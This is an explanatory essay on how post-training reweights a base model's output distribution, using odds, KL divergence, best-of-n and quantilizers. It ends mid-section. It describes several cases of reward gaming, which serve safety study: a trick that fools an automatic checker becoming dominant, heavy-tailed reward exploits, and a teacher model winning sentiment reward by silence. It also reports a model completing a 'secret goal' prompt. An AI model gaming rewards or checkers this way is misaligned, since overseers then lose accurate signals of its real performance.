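# Why reweighting a base model's output distribution can still produce large behavioral change

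## The claim that post-training only selects

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. This stage is called pretraining, and a model with only this training is a base model. All later training is called post-training, whether it uses human-written demonstrations, human preferences between responses, or automatic rewards for correct answers. The chat assistants in public use are post-trained models.

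People often say that post-training only selects among responses the base model could already have given, making some more common and others rarer. This may well be true of a good deal of post-training, but it does not follow that post-training changes little, as people often conclude.

### Responses, behaviors and weights

A base model's responses are produced by sampling: a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again for the next token until the response ends. The probability of a complete response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt make up the model's output distribution. Two samples for the same prompt will usually differ, and an improbable response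 will eventually appear if someone samples enough times.

Lambert prompted the base model Llama 3.1 405B and the post-trained model Tülu 3 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both began by correctly naming George W. Bush. The base model then drifted through the governorship of Florida, an executive order and a note on the Gregorian calendar, while the post-trained model gave the dates of Bush's two terms and stopped.

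People usually want to know how often a model refuses, flatters, or gets a sum right, rather than how often it produces one exact string of words. A behavior here means a set of responses that share a property, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. Because that set can include an immense number of differently worded responses, a behavior can be common even when each response is extremely improbable.

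Reweighting an output distribution means multiplying each response's probability by a weight, then rescaling so the probabilities sum to one. Responses with large weights become more likely, and those with small weights become less likely. A response that starts with probability zero stays at zero whatever its weight, so reweighting selects in the sense that it can't add new responses. The simplest case is a filter that keeps or discards sampled responses. A strict filter gives each response a weight of one or zero, while a laxer one that keeps some fraction of a certain kind of response gives that kind a weight in between.

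Developers do use filters this way in rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as among the most widely used and least documented methods in the field. They sample perhaps 10 to 30 responses for each prompt, score them with a reward model (a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer), and keep the best. They then fine-tune the original model on those responses, training it further to predict them token by token. Only the fine-tuning changes the network, pushing its output distribution toward the filtered one.

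Much other post-training fits the same description, at least in theory. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, treat training on demonstrations and training on rewards as two ways of reweighting the base model's distribution. The description fits reward training closely when the objective also penalizes the model for moving away from the base model, because the best attainable distribution is then a reweighting of the base distribution. For demonstrations, they derive the weights that would turn the base model's distribution into that of the demonstrations. These weights exist as long as the base model gave every demonstrated response some probability, though they caution that fine-tuning in practice never computes them.

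### From superficial alignment to elicitation

*LIMA* (Zhou et al., 2023) gave the selection claim its best-known name, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (the training that fits a model to its users) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with them. If so, Zhou et al. reasoned, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts with responses, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 of these examples from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Crowd workers then compared the model with other assistants on 300 test prompts. They judged its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and than those of DaVinci003,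 which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, in 65%.

That was a striking result for a thousand examples, but it tests only part of the hypothesis. The workers judged which chat response they liked better, and they still preferred GPT-4's in most cases. Lambert accepts that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially, but objects to the lesson people drew from this. Gains on chat evaluations do not always carry over to harder skills. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can also lead a base model to write out long chains of reasoning and score higher on a range of reasoning tests, which is hard to describe as just a change in format.

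The superficial alignment hypothesis has been hard to assess partly because it was imprecise. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" lacked exact definitions, so supporters could offer different kinds of evidence. Some cited how few examples a model needs, others how few of its parameters have to change, and others how well a model can perform with a well-designed prompt and no training. Critics took the hypothesis to imply that a little fine-tuning should achieve all the improvement a model can make on a task, and found that often it does not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis in terms of information, as the claim that for many complex tasks, access to a pretrained model greatly reduces the length of the shortest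 program that performs well. That version can be tested, although they see no principled way to decide how short a program must be before the word "superficial" applies.

Lambert himself defended a closely related hypothesis under another name. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, presents post-training as extracting and amplifying valuable behaviors that the base model already has. On this reading, reinforcement learning also strengthens behaviors that were latent after pretraining. Although this is one of the plainest statements of the selection claim, Lambert used it to explain why post-training achieves so much. His example was OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose average score on a set of benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. He has since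 narrowed the claim. In the current version of his book, he expects elicitation to remain the right description only for lighter post-training, as developers of frontier models spend a growing share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

A more mathematical form of the claim compares training to conditioning. Conditioning a probability distribution on a fact means discarding the outcomes that conflict with the fact and rescaling the rest, as a strict filter does to responses. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model is a graded version of this. The base model is treated as a prior belief and the reward as evidence, and training approximates the updated belief. Their result describes the distribution that training aims at, which a real training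 run may not reach.

Li and Liu use the idea of selection most cautiously. They observe that a language model gives some probability to a great many token sequences, so it means very little that a response was possible before post-training. They define a model's accessible support as what it can produce in practice with limited sampling and search. They count post-training as elicitation if it reweights behaviors within this support, and as creation if it enlarges the support. In their view, neither training on demonstrations nor training on rewards is inherently elicitation or creation.

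### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, puts forward a version of the claim that concerns characters. It starts from the fact that a model cannot predict human writing well without modeling the people in it. To continue a speech, a forum quarrel or a scene between two rivals for a job, a base model must represent what such people want and how they talk. The paper calls these simulated characters personas. In this account, users talk to one of these personas, "the Assistant", which post-training refines.

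*The Persona Selection Model* formally states the claim in four steps. First, pretraining gives the model a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude, or manipulative. Second, each post-training example acts as evidence, raising the weight of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would have given that response and lowering the weight of the others. Third, the result is still a distribution over Assistants, so chance and the context of a conversation continue to affect which one appears. Fourth, the Assistant persona largely determines how the finished product behaves, so anyone trying to predict that behavior should ask what the Assistant would do.

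In this account, post-training reweights characters rather than single responses, so training on a narrow task can change answers to unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, and said there were 38 American states. A writer who uses those bird names probably lived then, so the training raised the weight of such writers on every topic.

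*The Persona Selection Model* explicitly leaves room for post-training to add new capabilities. No character in the pretraining text knows the syntax that Anthropic's models use to call external tools, so a language model has to learn it in post-training. The paper describes this as learning that the Assistant knows the syntax. It does not claim that the Assistant is one consistent person in every context or that the language model always stays in character, and it leaves open whether the persona explains everything an assistant does. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *The persona selection model*, describes post-training as filling out the Assistant "but not fundamentally changing its nature". It expresses less confidence about how complete the persona selection model is and whether it will hold under longer and more intensive post-training.

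Marks and colleagues describe the general idea that post-training is merely elicitation as common among some AI developers. They consider it very poorly understood how far this is true, and they cite experiments on both sides. They find the strict view that fine-tuning simply is conditioning somewhat too strong for the evidence. They expect heavier post-training to weaken the case for elicitation over time, though they did not find that their model predicted any worse during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal.

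### Credit for an assistant's character

If post-training only selects among characters learned in pretraining, then an assistant's good and bad traits both come from the pretraining text, and much of the interest in the selection claim comes from this implication. In one example, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the opening of a private thought about not revealing "my secret goal of", and the model completed it with "making paperclips". This is the stock goal of runaway machines in writing about AI, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training rewarded it. Because the prompt already mentioned a secret goal, the completion is no evidence that the model had one, but it is decent evidence that the paperclip content came from pretraining.

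When an assistant behaves badly, a developer who credits its character to pretraining will examine the corpus, while one who credits it to post-training will examine the rewards and the people who set them. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of admirable AI systems to the training text. They cite a 2026 experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI in the pretraining data led to a better-behaved assistant after post-training, and more descriptions of badly behaved AI led to a worse one.

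### A behavior seen once in ten thousand responses

A base model might show some behavior in 1 out of 10,000 responses to a certain kind of prompt. The behavior could be a blunt refusal, a subtle lie or an unusually careful proof, since only its rarity matters here. Someone who tried the model for an afternoon would probably never see the behavior, so they would describe the model without mentioning it.

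Now a developer samples a very large number of responses, keeps only those showing B, and fine-tunes the base model on them. If the fine-tuning works, B becomes the typical response, even though every response in the training set came from the base model. Li and Liu call this kind of change tail reweighting, and they warn that it is especially easy to mistake for the creation of a new capability because the gain in measured performance can be large.

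"Post-training only selected" accurately describes what happened to B, even though a user of the first model would almost never have seen B and a user of the second would see it nearly every time. How much a given filter changes the frequency of a rare behavior is a matter of arithmetic, and saying that post-training "only" selects doesn't limit the size of the change. It is also hard to say which stage deserves credit for B. Pretraining supplied every instance of B, but it also supplied the other 9,999 of every 10,000 responses, and a developer with the opposite filter could have turned the same base model into an assistant that hardly ever shows B.

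## How far reweighting can move a rare behavior

### The odds rule

In this example, a rare behavior B has probability p = 0.0001 under the base model. Its odds are p/(1 − p), or 1 to 9,999. Odds are easier to work with than probabilities here because reweighting multiplies them by a single factor.

Suppose a developer's weights average u over the responses in B and v over all the others, counting each response in proportion to its base probability. After the multiplication, the responses in B add up to p × u and the others to (1 − p) × v. Rescaling divides both sums by the same number, so the ratio between them stays the same. This gives a simple rule:

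new odds of B = old odds of B × (u ÷ v)

A filter that keeps all of B and half of everything else doubles the odds of B. A filter that keeps 2% of B and 1% of everything else also doubles them, but it discards nearly all of the samples. How the weights vary within B affects which kind of B response becomes typical, but not how common B becomes.

For B to appear in half of all responses, the ratio of u to v has to be 9,999, which is hard for a filter to achieve. A classifier that is right 99% of the time keeps 99% of B responses and 1% of the others. The ratio is then 99, and B rises from 0.01% of responses to just under 1% of those kept. The rest are false positives, for the same reason that most positive results in screening for a very rare disease are false. Even a filter that keeps every B response can let through only about 1 in 10,000 of the others if B is to reach one half, and about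 1 in a million if B is to reach 99%.

Filters designed for other purposes usually move B much less. If a politeness filter kept 60% of B responses and 20% of the rest, it would triple the odds of B, but B would still turn up in only 3 of every 10,000 responses. A large change in one pass takes strong selection for B or for something that closely tracks it, though weak selection can add up if a developer repeats it on each new model's output.

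### The cost of conditioning

Researchers usually measure how far training has moved a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its output distribution and the base model's. Each response has a log ratio, which is the natural logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one. The KL divergence is the average of these log ratios over responses sampled from the new distribution. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

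Conditioning on an event E, as a strict filter does, has a particularly simple KL divergence. Rescaling divides the probability of each response in E by P(E), the total that E had before, so each becomes 1/P(E) times as likely. Since the logarithm is the same for all of them, so is the average:

KL = −ln P(E)

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 post on optimizing imperfect objectives, gives the same result for sampling repeatedly until an output falls in a chosen set. For B, the KL divergence is ln 10,000, or 9.21 nats. KL divergence grows with the logarithm of rarity, so a behavior a hundred times rarer would require 13.8 nats, only 4.6 more.

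A developer may want B in only some share a of responses. The cheapest way is to multiply every response in B by one factor and every other response by another, since any further rearrangement inside either group adds to the divergence. The cost is then

KL = a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

With a at one half, the first term is 4.26 nats and the second is −0.35, for a total of 3.91. The same calculation for other shares gives:

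| New share of B | Odds multiplied by | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 9,999 | 3.91 |
| 90% | 89,991 | 7.96 |
| 99% | 989,901 | 9.06 |
| 100% | infinite | 9.21 |

The early part of the shift requires little KL divergence. One nat is enough to take B from 0.01% to about 15.5% of responses, and can raise a one-in-a-million behavior to about 9.5%, which makes it 95,000 times as common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a useful approximation for when the new share a is small but still much larger than p. The required divergence is then about a ln(a/p) nats. The behavior's original rarity affects this figure only through the logarithm, which is multiplied by the small share a.

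The logarithm can still be very large when an output is extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences that a reward model would score highly, and the best one they found had a log-probability of around −1,340 under a Llama 2 chat model. Producing that sequence in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats, more than making B universal would. A limit on KL divergence can therefore rule out a specific string that nobody would ever sample, while still letting a behavior become common if someone could find it by sampling ten thousand times.

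### Best-of-n sampling

The formulas so far say how far the distribution moves, and nothing about the work of moving it. In best-of-n sampling, the selection step of rejection sampling, a program draws n responses and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose the scorer ranks every B response above every other response. The program then returns B whenever at least one of the n samples shows it, which happens with probability

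1 − (1 − p)^n

With 30 samples, the top of the range Lambert gave, this is 0.3%. The behavior is thirty times as common as before, but most users would still never see it. Reaching 50% takes about 6,930 samples, and reaching 99% takes about 46,000. Best-of-n can make an event at most n times as likely, because each of the n samples gives it only one chance to appear.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 7.84 nats for n = 6,930, but a 50% share of B requires only 3.91 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain the discrepancy in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, where they prove that the formula, which many earlier papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound.

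Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better output almost every time, so the true divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. They also worked through a model with five outputs in which the best has a probability of 0.0001, the same as B. Its divergence levels off early and stays flat until n gets close to 10,000, when the best output starts to appear among the samples.

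The formula is accurate when each response is so improbable that it almost never appears twice among the n samples, and when no two responses have the same score. Long responses from a language model often meet the first condition. A scorer that checks only for B fails the second, because it gives all B responses one score and all other responses another. If it also ranked the responses within each group, best-of-6,930 would favor the top-scoring B responses, or the top-scoring others when no B response appeared. This extra selection accounts for the other 3.93 nats and doesn't make B more common.

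Fixing n in advance is also a rather inefficient way to get B. A program could instead keep sampling until a B response appears, a method that Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. This takes 1/p draws on average (10,000 here), about 44% more than best-of-6,930, but it returns B every time instead of half the time. Its KL divergence from the base model is 9.21 nats, the same as for conditioning on B.

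Drawing ten thousand samples for every answer would take far too much compute in a chat product, but a trained model can give B on the first try. A distance of 9.21 nats is also not unusual for training. OpenAI reported that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning had typically reached around 10 nats before the quality it was meant to improve began to fall. Best-of-n would have needed an n of around 60,000 to go that far.

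### Small changes per token and large changes per response

A divergence of 10 nats over a whole response can look tiny when reported per token. A lemma in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes token probabilities, shows that the KL divergence between two distributions over whole responses equals the sum of the divergences at each token position, averaged over text that the new model writes.

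Raising one token's probability from 50% to 60%, with its alternatives falling in proportion, produces a KL divergence from the base model of about 0.02 nats. Few readers would notice a change of that size in a single token. But 0.02 nats per token over 500 tokens adds up to 10 nats, which is enough to condition on an event of probability 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000. The total doesn't show whether training has used the 10 nats in this way, since harmless changes in word choice could add up to the same figure. But a low average per token is poor evidence that the model behaves as it did before.

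Conditioning can also produce this sort of gradual drift. When the base model has written part of a response, there is some chance that the finished response will fall in E, and each possible next token can raise or lower that chance. Conditioning on E multiplies each token's probability by the chance after that token divided by the chance before it. Over a complete response in E, these factors multiply to exactly 1/P(E), because each numerator cancels the next denominator. If E depends on a slight tendency throughout the text, the change will be spread thinly over many tokens. If the first few words mostly settle whether the response falls in E, most of the change will be in those words, and the rest will look much like the base model's own writing.

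Cohen, Bengio and colleagues observed the second pattern in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). They trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The base model Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference for the teacher. They built the teacher so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a 256-token episode could not exceed a fixed limit. With a limit of 20 nats, under 0.08 per token, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing either, and the sentiment model scored an empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward.

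Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. Once the transcript contained several empty turns, Mixtral predicted more of them, so the teacher could keep producing them with almost no further divergence. With a limit of 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less reliably. When Cohen and colleagues made the episodes longer but kept the total limit fixed, the average divergence per token fell, but empty turns were no less frequent, and with 20 nats they were more frequent. They advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than divergence per token.

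A limit of 10 nats allows conditioning on something the base model does about once in 22,000 times, but Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They suggest that in unfamiliar situations a predictive model keeps some probability on simple patterns, even ones that the people it imitates would never produce. If they are right, some rare behaviors that reweighting can amplify come from the model's uncertainty about its training text and have no close counterpart in the text itself.

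Changing only the first few tokens of a response can also improve accuracy. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) gave the base model Olmo-3-7B a two-token opening that ended in "Okay" and let it write the rest of each answer. Its accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. In their own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of this opening from 0.14 to 0.65. By the formula for partial shares, that change alone requires at least 0.68 nats, or about 0.0001 nats per token over a whole response, since responses with the opening averaged 6,700 tokens. Wang and colleagues found that the divergence between the base and trained models peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small after that, a pattern that an average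 would hide. Changing the opening is not always enough. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) needed the trained model's choices at about 4% of token positions to recover 90.5% of its gain on harder problems.

### Total variation and caps on the probability ratio

KL divergence is only one way to measure distance, and a poor guide to what a user would notice. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. When a developer raises B by uniform factors inside and outside it, the total variation is simply the new share of B minus the old one. The three rows below all describe a behavior that ends up in half of all responses:

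| Base probability of B | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Growth in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.61 | 0.49 | 50-fold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.91 | 0.4999 | 5,000-fold |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.21 | 0.499999 | 500,000-fold |

In all three cases, a user who had never seen B would now see it half the time, and total variation is almost the same. From one row to the next, KL divergence rises by 2.3 nats, while the factor by which B's probability increases becomes a hundred times larger.

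A very small KL divergence guarantees a small change in behavior. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. If the divergence over a whole response is 0.02 nats, no behavior's probability can change by more than 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1, the maximum possible total variation, so the inequality no longer guarantees anything. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 500 tokens, well past that point.

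Total variation would still be a bad thing to limit during training. A limit of 0.1 would let an event the base model never produces appear in 10% of responses, whereas a finite KL divergence rules such events out. Cohen and colleagues also prove that under a limit on total variation, only reward-maximizing actions become more likely, even if the base distribution is perfectly trustworthy. This is dangerous if the reward is slightly wrong.

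A stricter approach is to cap the growth in probability directly. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which does this, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantilizer ranks actions by score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples from that fraction according to the base probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a short proof that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. Actions above the cutoff become exactly 1/q times as likely, those below it drop to zero, and an action that straddles it falls in between. Since the cap applies to every action, it also applies to every set of actions, including a behavior such as B.

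With q = 0.01, B can rise from 0.0001 to at most 0.01, and the quantilizer's KL divergence is at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. If a developer allowed the same KL divergence without capping the ratio, B could reach about 57% of responses. A KL limit constrains the average logarithm of the ratio, so it allows a large increase in one rare behavior as long as everything else shrinks by a modest factor. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a measure between the ratio cap and the KL limit, the average of the ratio without the logarithm. Raising B to one half gives an average ratio of about 2,500, and halving B's base probability roughly doubles that figure.

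The cap limits how much harm quantilizers can do in ways the score leaves out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes Taylor's result: a 0.1-quantilizer has an expected harm at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. This is because an action's contribution to the expected harm grows only as much as its probability does. Carey shows that the guarantee disappears if the score can leave out unlimited benefits as well as harms, because large hidden benefits among the discarded actions could offset large hidden harms among the remaining ones in the base distribution. In his experiments on three simulated control and game tasks, quantilizers always did better than systems that maximized a flawed score, but they clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations in only one task.

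The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution, and it holds only if the cap applies to the whole response rather than to each token. If each token could become twice as likely, a sequence of fourteen tokens could become more than 16,000 times as likely, which is enough for B to appear in every response. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes many decisions in a row.

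The cap also applies to good behavior. If B were an unusually careful proof, a 0.01-quantilizer could produce it in at most 1% of responses. A developer who wanted it half the time would need q to be 0.0002 or less, which would also let a harmful behavior become 5,000 times as likely. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, considers building a quantilizer by sampling many times from a language model and keeping the top output. It concludes that this method becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful.

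## What a reward objective with a KL penalty allows

Developers who train a language model with rewards usually limit its drift by subtracting a KL penalty from the reward, not by capping how much more likely a response can become. The reward R(y) is a number for each response y. It could be a reward model's score, or simply 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training objective is

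average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model

The coefficient β sets how much reward the objective subtracts for each nat of KL divergence from the base model. With β at 0.1, for example, a change that adds 10 nats improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 1.

### The optimum

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive the best distribution in a few steps. Let P(y) be the base model's probability for a response and Q(y) the new model's. The objective is a single average over responses sampled from Q:

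average of [R(y) − β ln(Q(y) ÷ P(y))]

Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns this into

−β × average of ln[Q(y) ÷ (P(y) × exp(R(y)/β))]

The products P(y) × exp(R(y)/β) don't add up to one. If Z is their total, dividing by Z gives a proper distribution:

Q*(y) = P(y) × exp(R(y)/β) ÷ Z

The objective then equals β ln Z minus β times the KL divergence of Q from Q*. The first term does not depend on Q. The KL divergence is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise, so Q* is the only optimum.

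This optimum is a reweighting of the base distribution, with weights that grow exponentially with the reward. Z cancels when we compare two responses:

new ratio = old ratio × exp(reward difference ÷ β)

Adding the same amount to every reward therefore changes nothing.

The Bayesian reading by Korbak and Perez follows from this formula, which has the form of Bayes' rule. The base distribution is the prior, exp(R(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for y, and Q* is the posterior. Statisticians call approximating a posterior by maximizing this kind of objective "variational inference". On this reading the penalty is essential, because without it the best distribution would put all its probability on the highest-reward response, even where many responses would be good.

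The Bayesian reading is mathematically exact. In ordinary inference, however, the strength of the evidence depends on how the data came about, while here the developer sets it by choosing β and the scale of the reward. The posterior is therefore only as sensible as those choices. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 1 counts as evidence of about 22,000 to 1, and halving β squares that figure.

### The threshold for a rare behavior

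Suppose that the behavior B, which has a base probability of 0.0001, always earns a reward of 1 and that every other response earns 0. The optimum multiplies the odds of B by exp(1/β):

| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of B at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 786 | 7.3% |
| 0.109 | about 10,000 | about 50% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

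The midpoint, where B has probability 1/2, comes when exp(1/β) equals 9,999, so β is about 0.109. Making B universal takes 9.21 nats of KL divergence, and at this β the resulting penalty is about 1, the same as the reward for B. At higher values of β the optimal policy keeps B uncommon, but as β falls below 0.109, B soon becomes nearly universal.

Most of the shift happens within a narrow range of β. B goes from 10% to 90% of responses as β falls from 0.143 to 0.088. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1, or keeping it at 0.2 and doubling all the rewards, raises B from 1.5% to 69%. Li and Liu point out that reward training can therefore produce changes in behavior that look sudden, once a reward gap divided by β outweighs a behavior's low prior probability.

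GX-Chen and colleagues checked this threshold on a toy model with 100 possible outputs. Two groups of outputs had high rewards, 0.75 and 1, but under the base distribution an output in the higher-reward group was only about a seventh as likely as one in the lower-reward group. The formula predicts that the preference flips at β = 0.132. After training, the model preferred the lower-reward group at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward group at β = 0.10.

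Even extreme rarity does little to prevent a behavior from becoming common. The midpoint is at β = 0.072 for a behavior seen once in a million responses and at β = 0.048 for one seen once in a billion. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that setting, a reward difference of just 0.1 multiplies the probability of the higher-reward response relative to the other by about 10^43.

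Rewards usually vary within a behavior, so B's share of the optimum depends on the average of exp(R/β) over B, which is determined mostly by the best-rewarded responses. Suppose half of the B responses receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. At β = 0.1, B would make up 52% of the optimum, almost all of it from the rewarded half. If every B response received 0.5, the average reward of B would be the same, but its share would be only 1.5%. A reward model that overrates a few odd examples of a behavior could therefore make those examples common, even if it scores the behavior modestly on average.

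At the optimum, two responses with the same reward keep the relative probability they had in the base model, whatever the value of β. Suppose B is a trick that fools an automatic checker and earns the same reward of 1 as an honest solution. On a problem that the base model solves honestly 30% of the time, there are 3,000 honest solutions for every use of the trick, so the trick never makes up more than about 0.03% of responses, however weak the penalty is. On a problem that the base model solves honestly once in a million attempts, the trick is a hundred times as common as an honest solution, and with a weak enough penalty it makes up more than 99% of responses. If training treated each problem separately, a flaw in the checker would mainly affect problems that the base model almost never solves.

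### Rare successes under a strong penalty

The same formula can leave a model almost unchanged. *SAGE* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies problems that require many steps and give a reward only at the end. In the Andrews–Curtis problem, for example, a solver tries to reduce the description of an algebraic group to a trivial one through a series of permitted moves. Most of these moves do not lead to a solution, so a model rarely reaches the reward by chance.

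They prove a limit on how far the optimum can be from the base model in such cases. If the base model succeeds with probability p, and rewards lie between 0 and Rmax, then the total variation distance is at most

(exp(Rmax/β) − 1) × p

Before rescaling, the larger weights on successful responses can add at most this amount to the total, so the unsuccessful responses can lose at most this amount when everything is rescaled.

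For B at β = 1, the bound is 0.00017, so the probability of any behavior changes by less than 0.02 percentage points. At β = 0.2 the bound is 0.0147, just above the actual change of 0.0145. At β = 0.1 it is 2.2, which is uninformative because total variation can't exceed 1. The bound passes 1 at a β of about 0.109, which is also where B reaches half of all responses.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that a reward given only at the end has limited effect when successes are rare. Their theorem supports this when the penalty is strong relative to how rare success is. Take a task of 100 steps in which the base model chooses correctly half the time at each step. The base model succeeds about once in 10^30 attempts, yet the optimum succeeds half the time at β = 0.014. At β = 0.001, a commonly used penalty, the optimum would succeed nearly every time.

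No training run would get there by ordinary sampling, because it would never produce a success to reward. Zeng and colleagues also report that when rewards are very rare, the penalty dominates the updates and keeps the model near its starting point. Their method addresses the lack of rewarded samples directly by adding guidance at the intermediate steps. In the 100-step case, that lack is a much greater obstacle than the KL penalty.

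### Heavy-tailed errors in the reward

A reward of 0 or 1 can make a rare exploit common. Kwa and colleagues prove that an unbounded reward can also fail while the exploit stays rare. They treat the reward as the sum of a response's true utility and an error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

Their construction raises the total probability of responses with reward above a large threshold t to c/t, for some fixed c. Each of those responses has a reward greater than t, so together they add roughly c or more to the average reward. As t grows, these responses become rarer in the new model too, and the KL divergence shrinks toward zero.

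For example, suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³. A model could produce errors above one million in 1 out of 100,000 responses, which would raise the average reward by at least 10 with a KL divergence of only about 0.0003 nats. If the chance of an error above t were exp(−t), which is not a heavy tail, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 10 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The average reward can rise without limit while the KL divergence approaches zero and the true utility ends up no better than the base model's. Almost every response would be the same as before. The result would look excellent to a developer who checked only the reward and the KL divergence.

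With a heavy-tailed reward, the total Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for Q* no longer gives a distribution. Kwa and colleagues note that their low-KL exploits are only one family of high-scoring models, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing. A bounded reward prevents the problem, but bounding can introduce other errors. For example, the reward for a stock-trading system should distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one, and a bound could hide that difference.

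Light tails are safer, but they don't guarantee high utility. If the error and the utility are independent and both light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty enough can raise the average utility to any level. This can fail when the error and the utility aren't independent. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the errors average zero at every level of utility but occur only among mediocre responses. Selecting for very high scores then mostly picks out mediocre responses with large errors, and the average utility falls back to where it started.

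They also tested two open reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model with the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's result on random tokens was ambiguous. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average. Raising that sequence to 1% of responses would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence and add less than 0.03 to the average reward.

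This is reassuring about those two models, but a search covers only a tiny part of the possible sequences, and later reward models could differ. Kwa and colleagues also note findings that training on reward models eventually lowers true quality, which independent light-tailed errors wouldn't explain. They suspect the errors depend on the utility, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't account for how well such training has worked.

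### A stronger penalty

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* argues that a KL penalty is too weak when a developer learns the reward from a fixed set of human comparisons. It proposes adding a chi-squared penalty, which penalizes the average ratio of new to old probability. Under the KL penalty alone, a response can become up to about exp(Rmax/β) times as likely, and the added penalty lowers that limit to roughly 1 + Rmax/β.

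At β = 0.1, B can rise to 69% of responses under the KL penalty alone, but under the combined penalty it can become only about nine times as common, or 0.09% of responses. For B to reach half of all responses under the combined penalty, β would have to fall to about 0.0002.

Penalizing the average ratio makes sense because this ratio limits how much worse a reward model can get as the distribution shifts. A reward model learns from responses that the reference model wrote, so its errors on those responses may be small. Under the new distribution, its average absolute error can be as large as its root-mean-square error under the reference model times the square root of the average ratio. When B rises to one half, the average ratio is about 2,500, so an error of 0.02 could grow to 1, as large as the whole reward for B. The combined penalty would prevent this, but it would restrict a rare good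 behavior just as much.

### Diversity at the optimum

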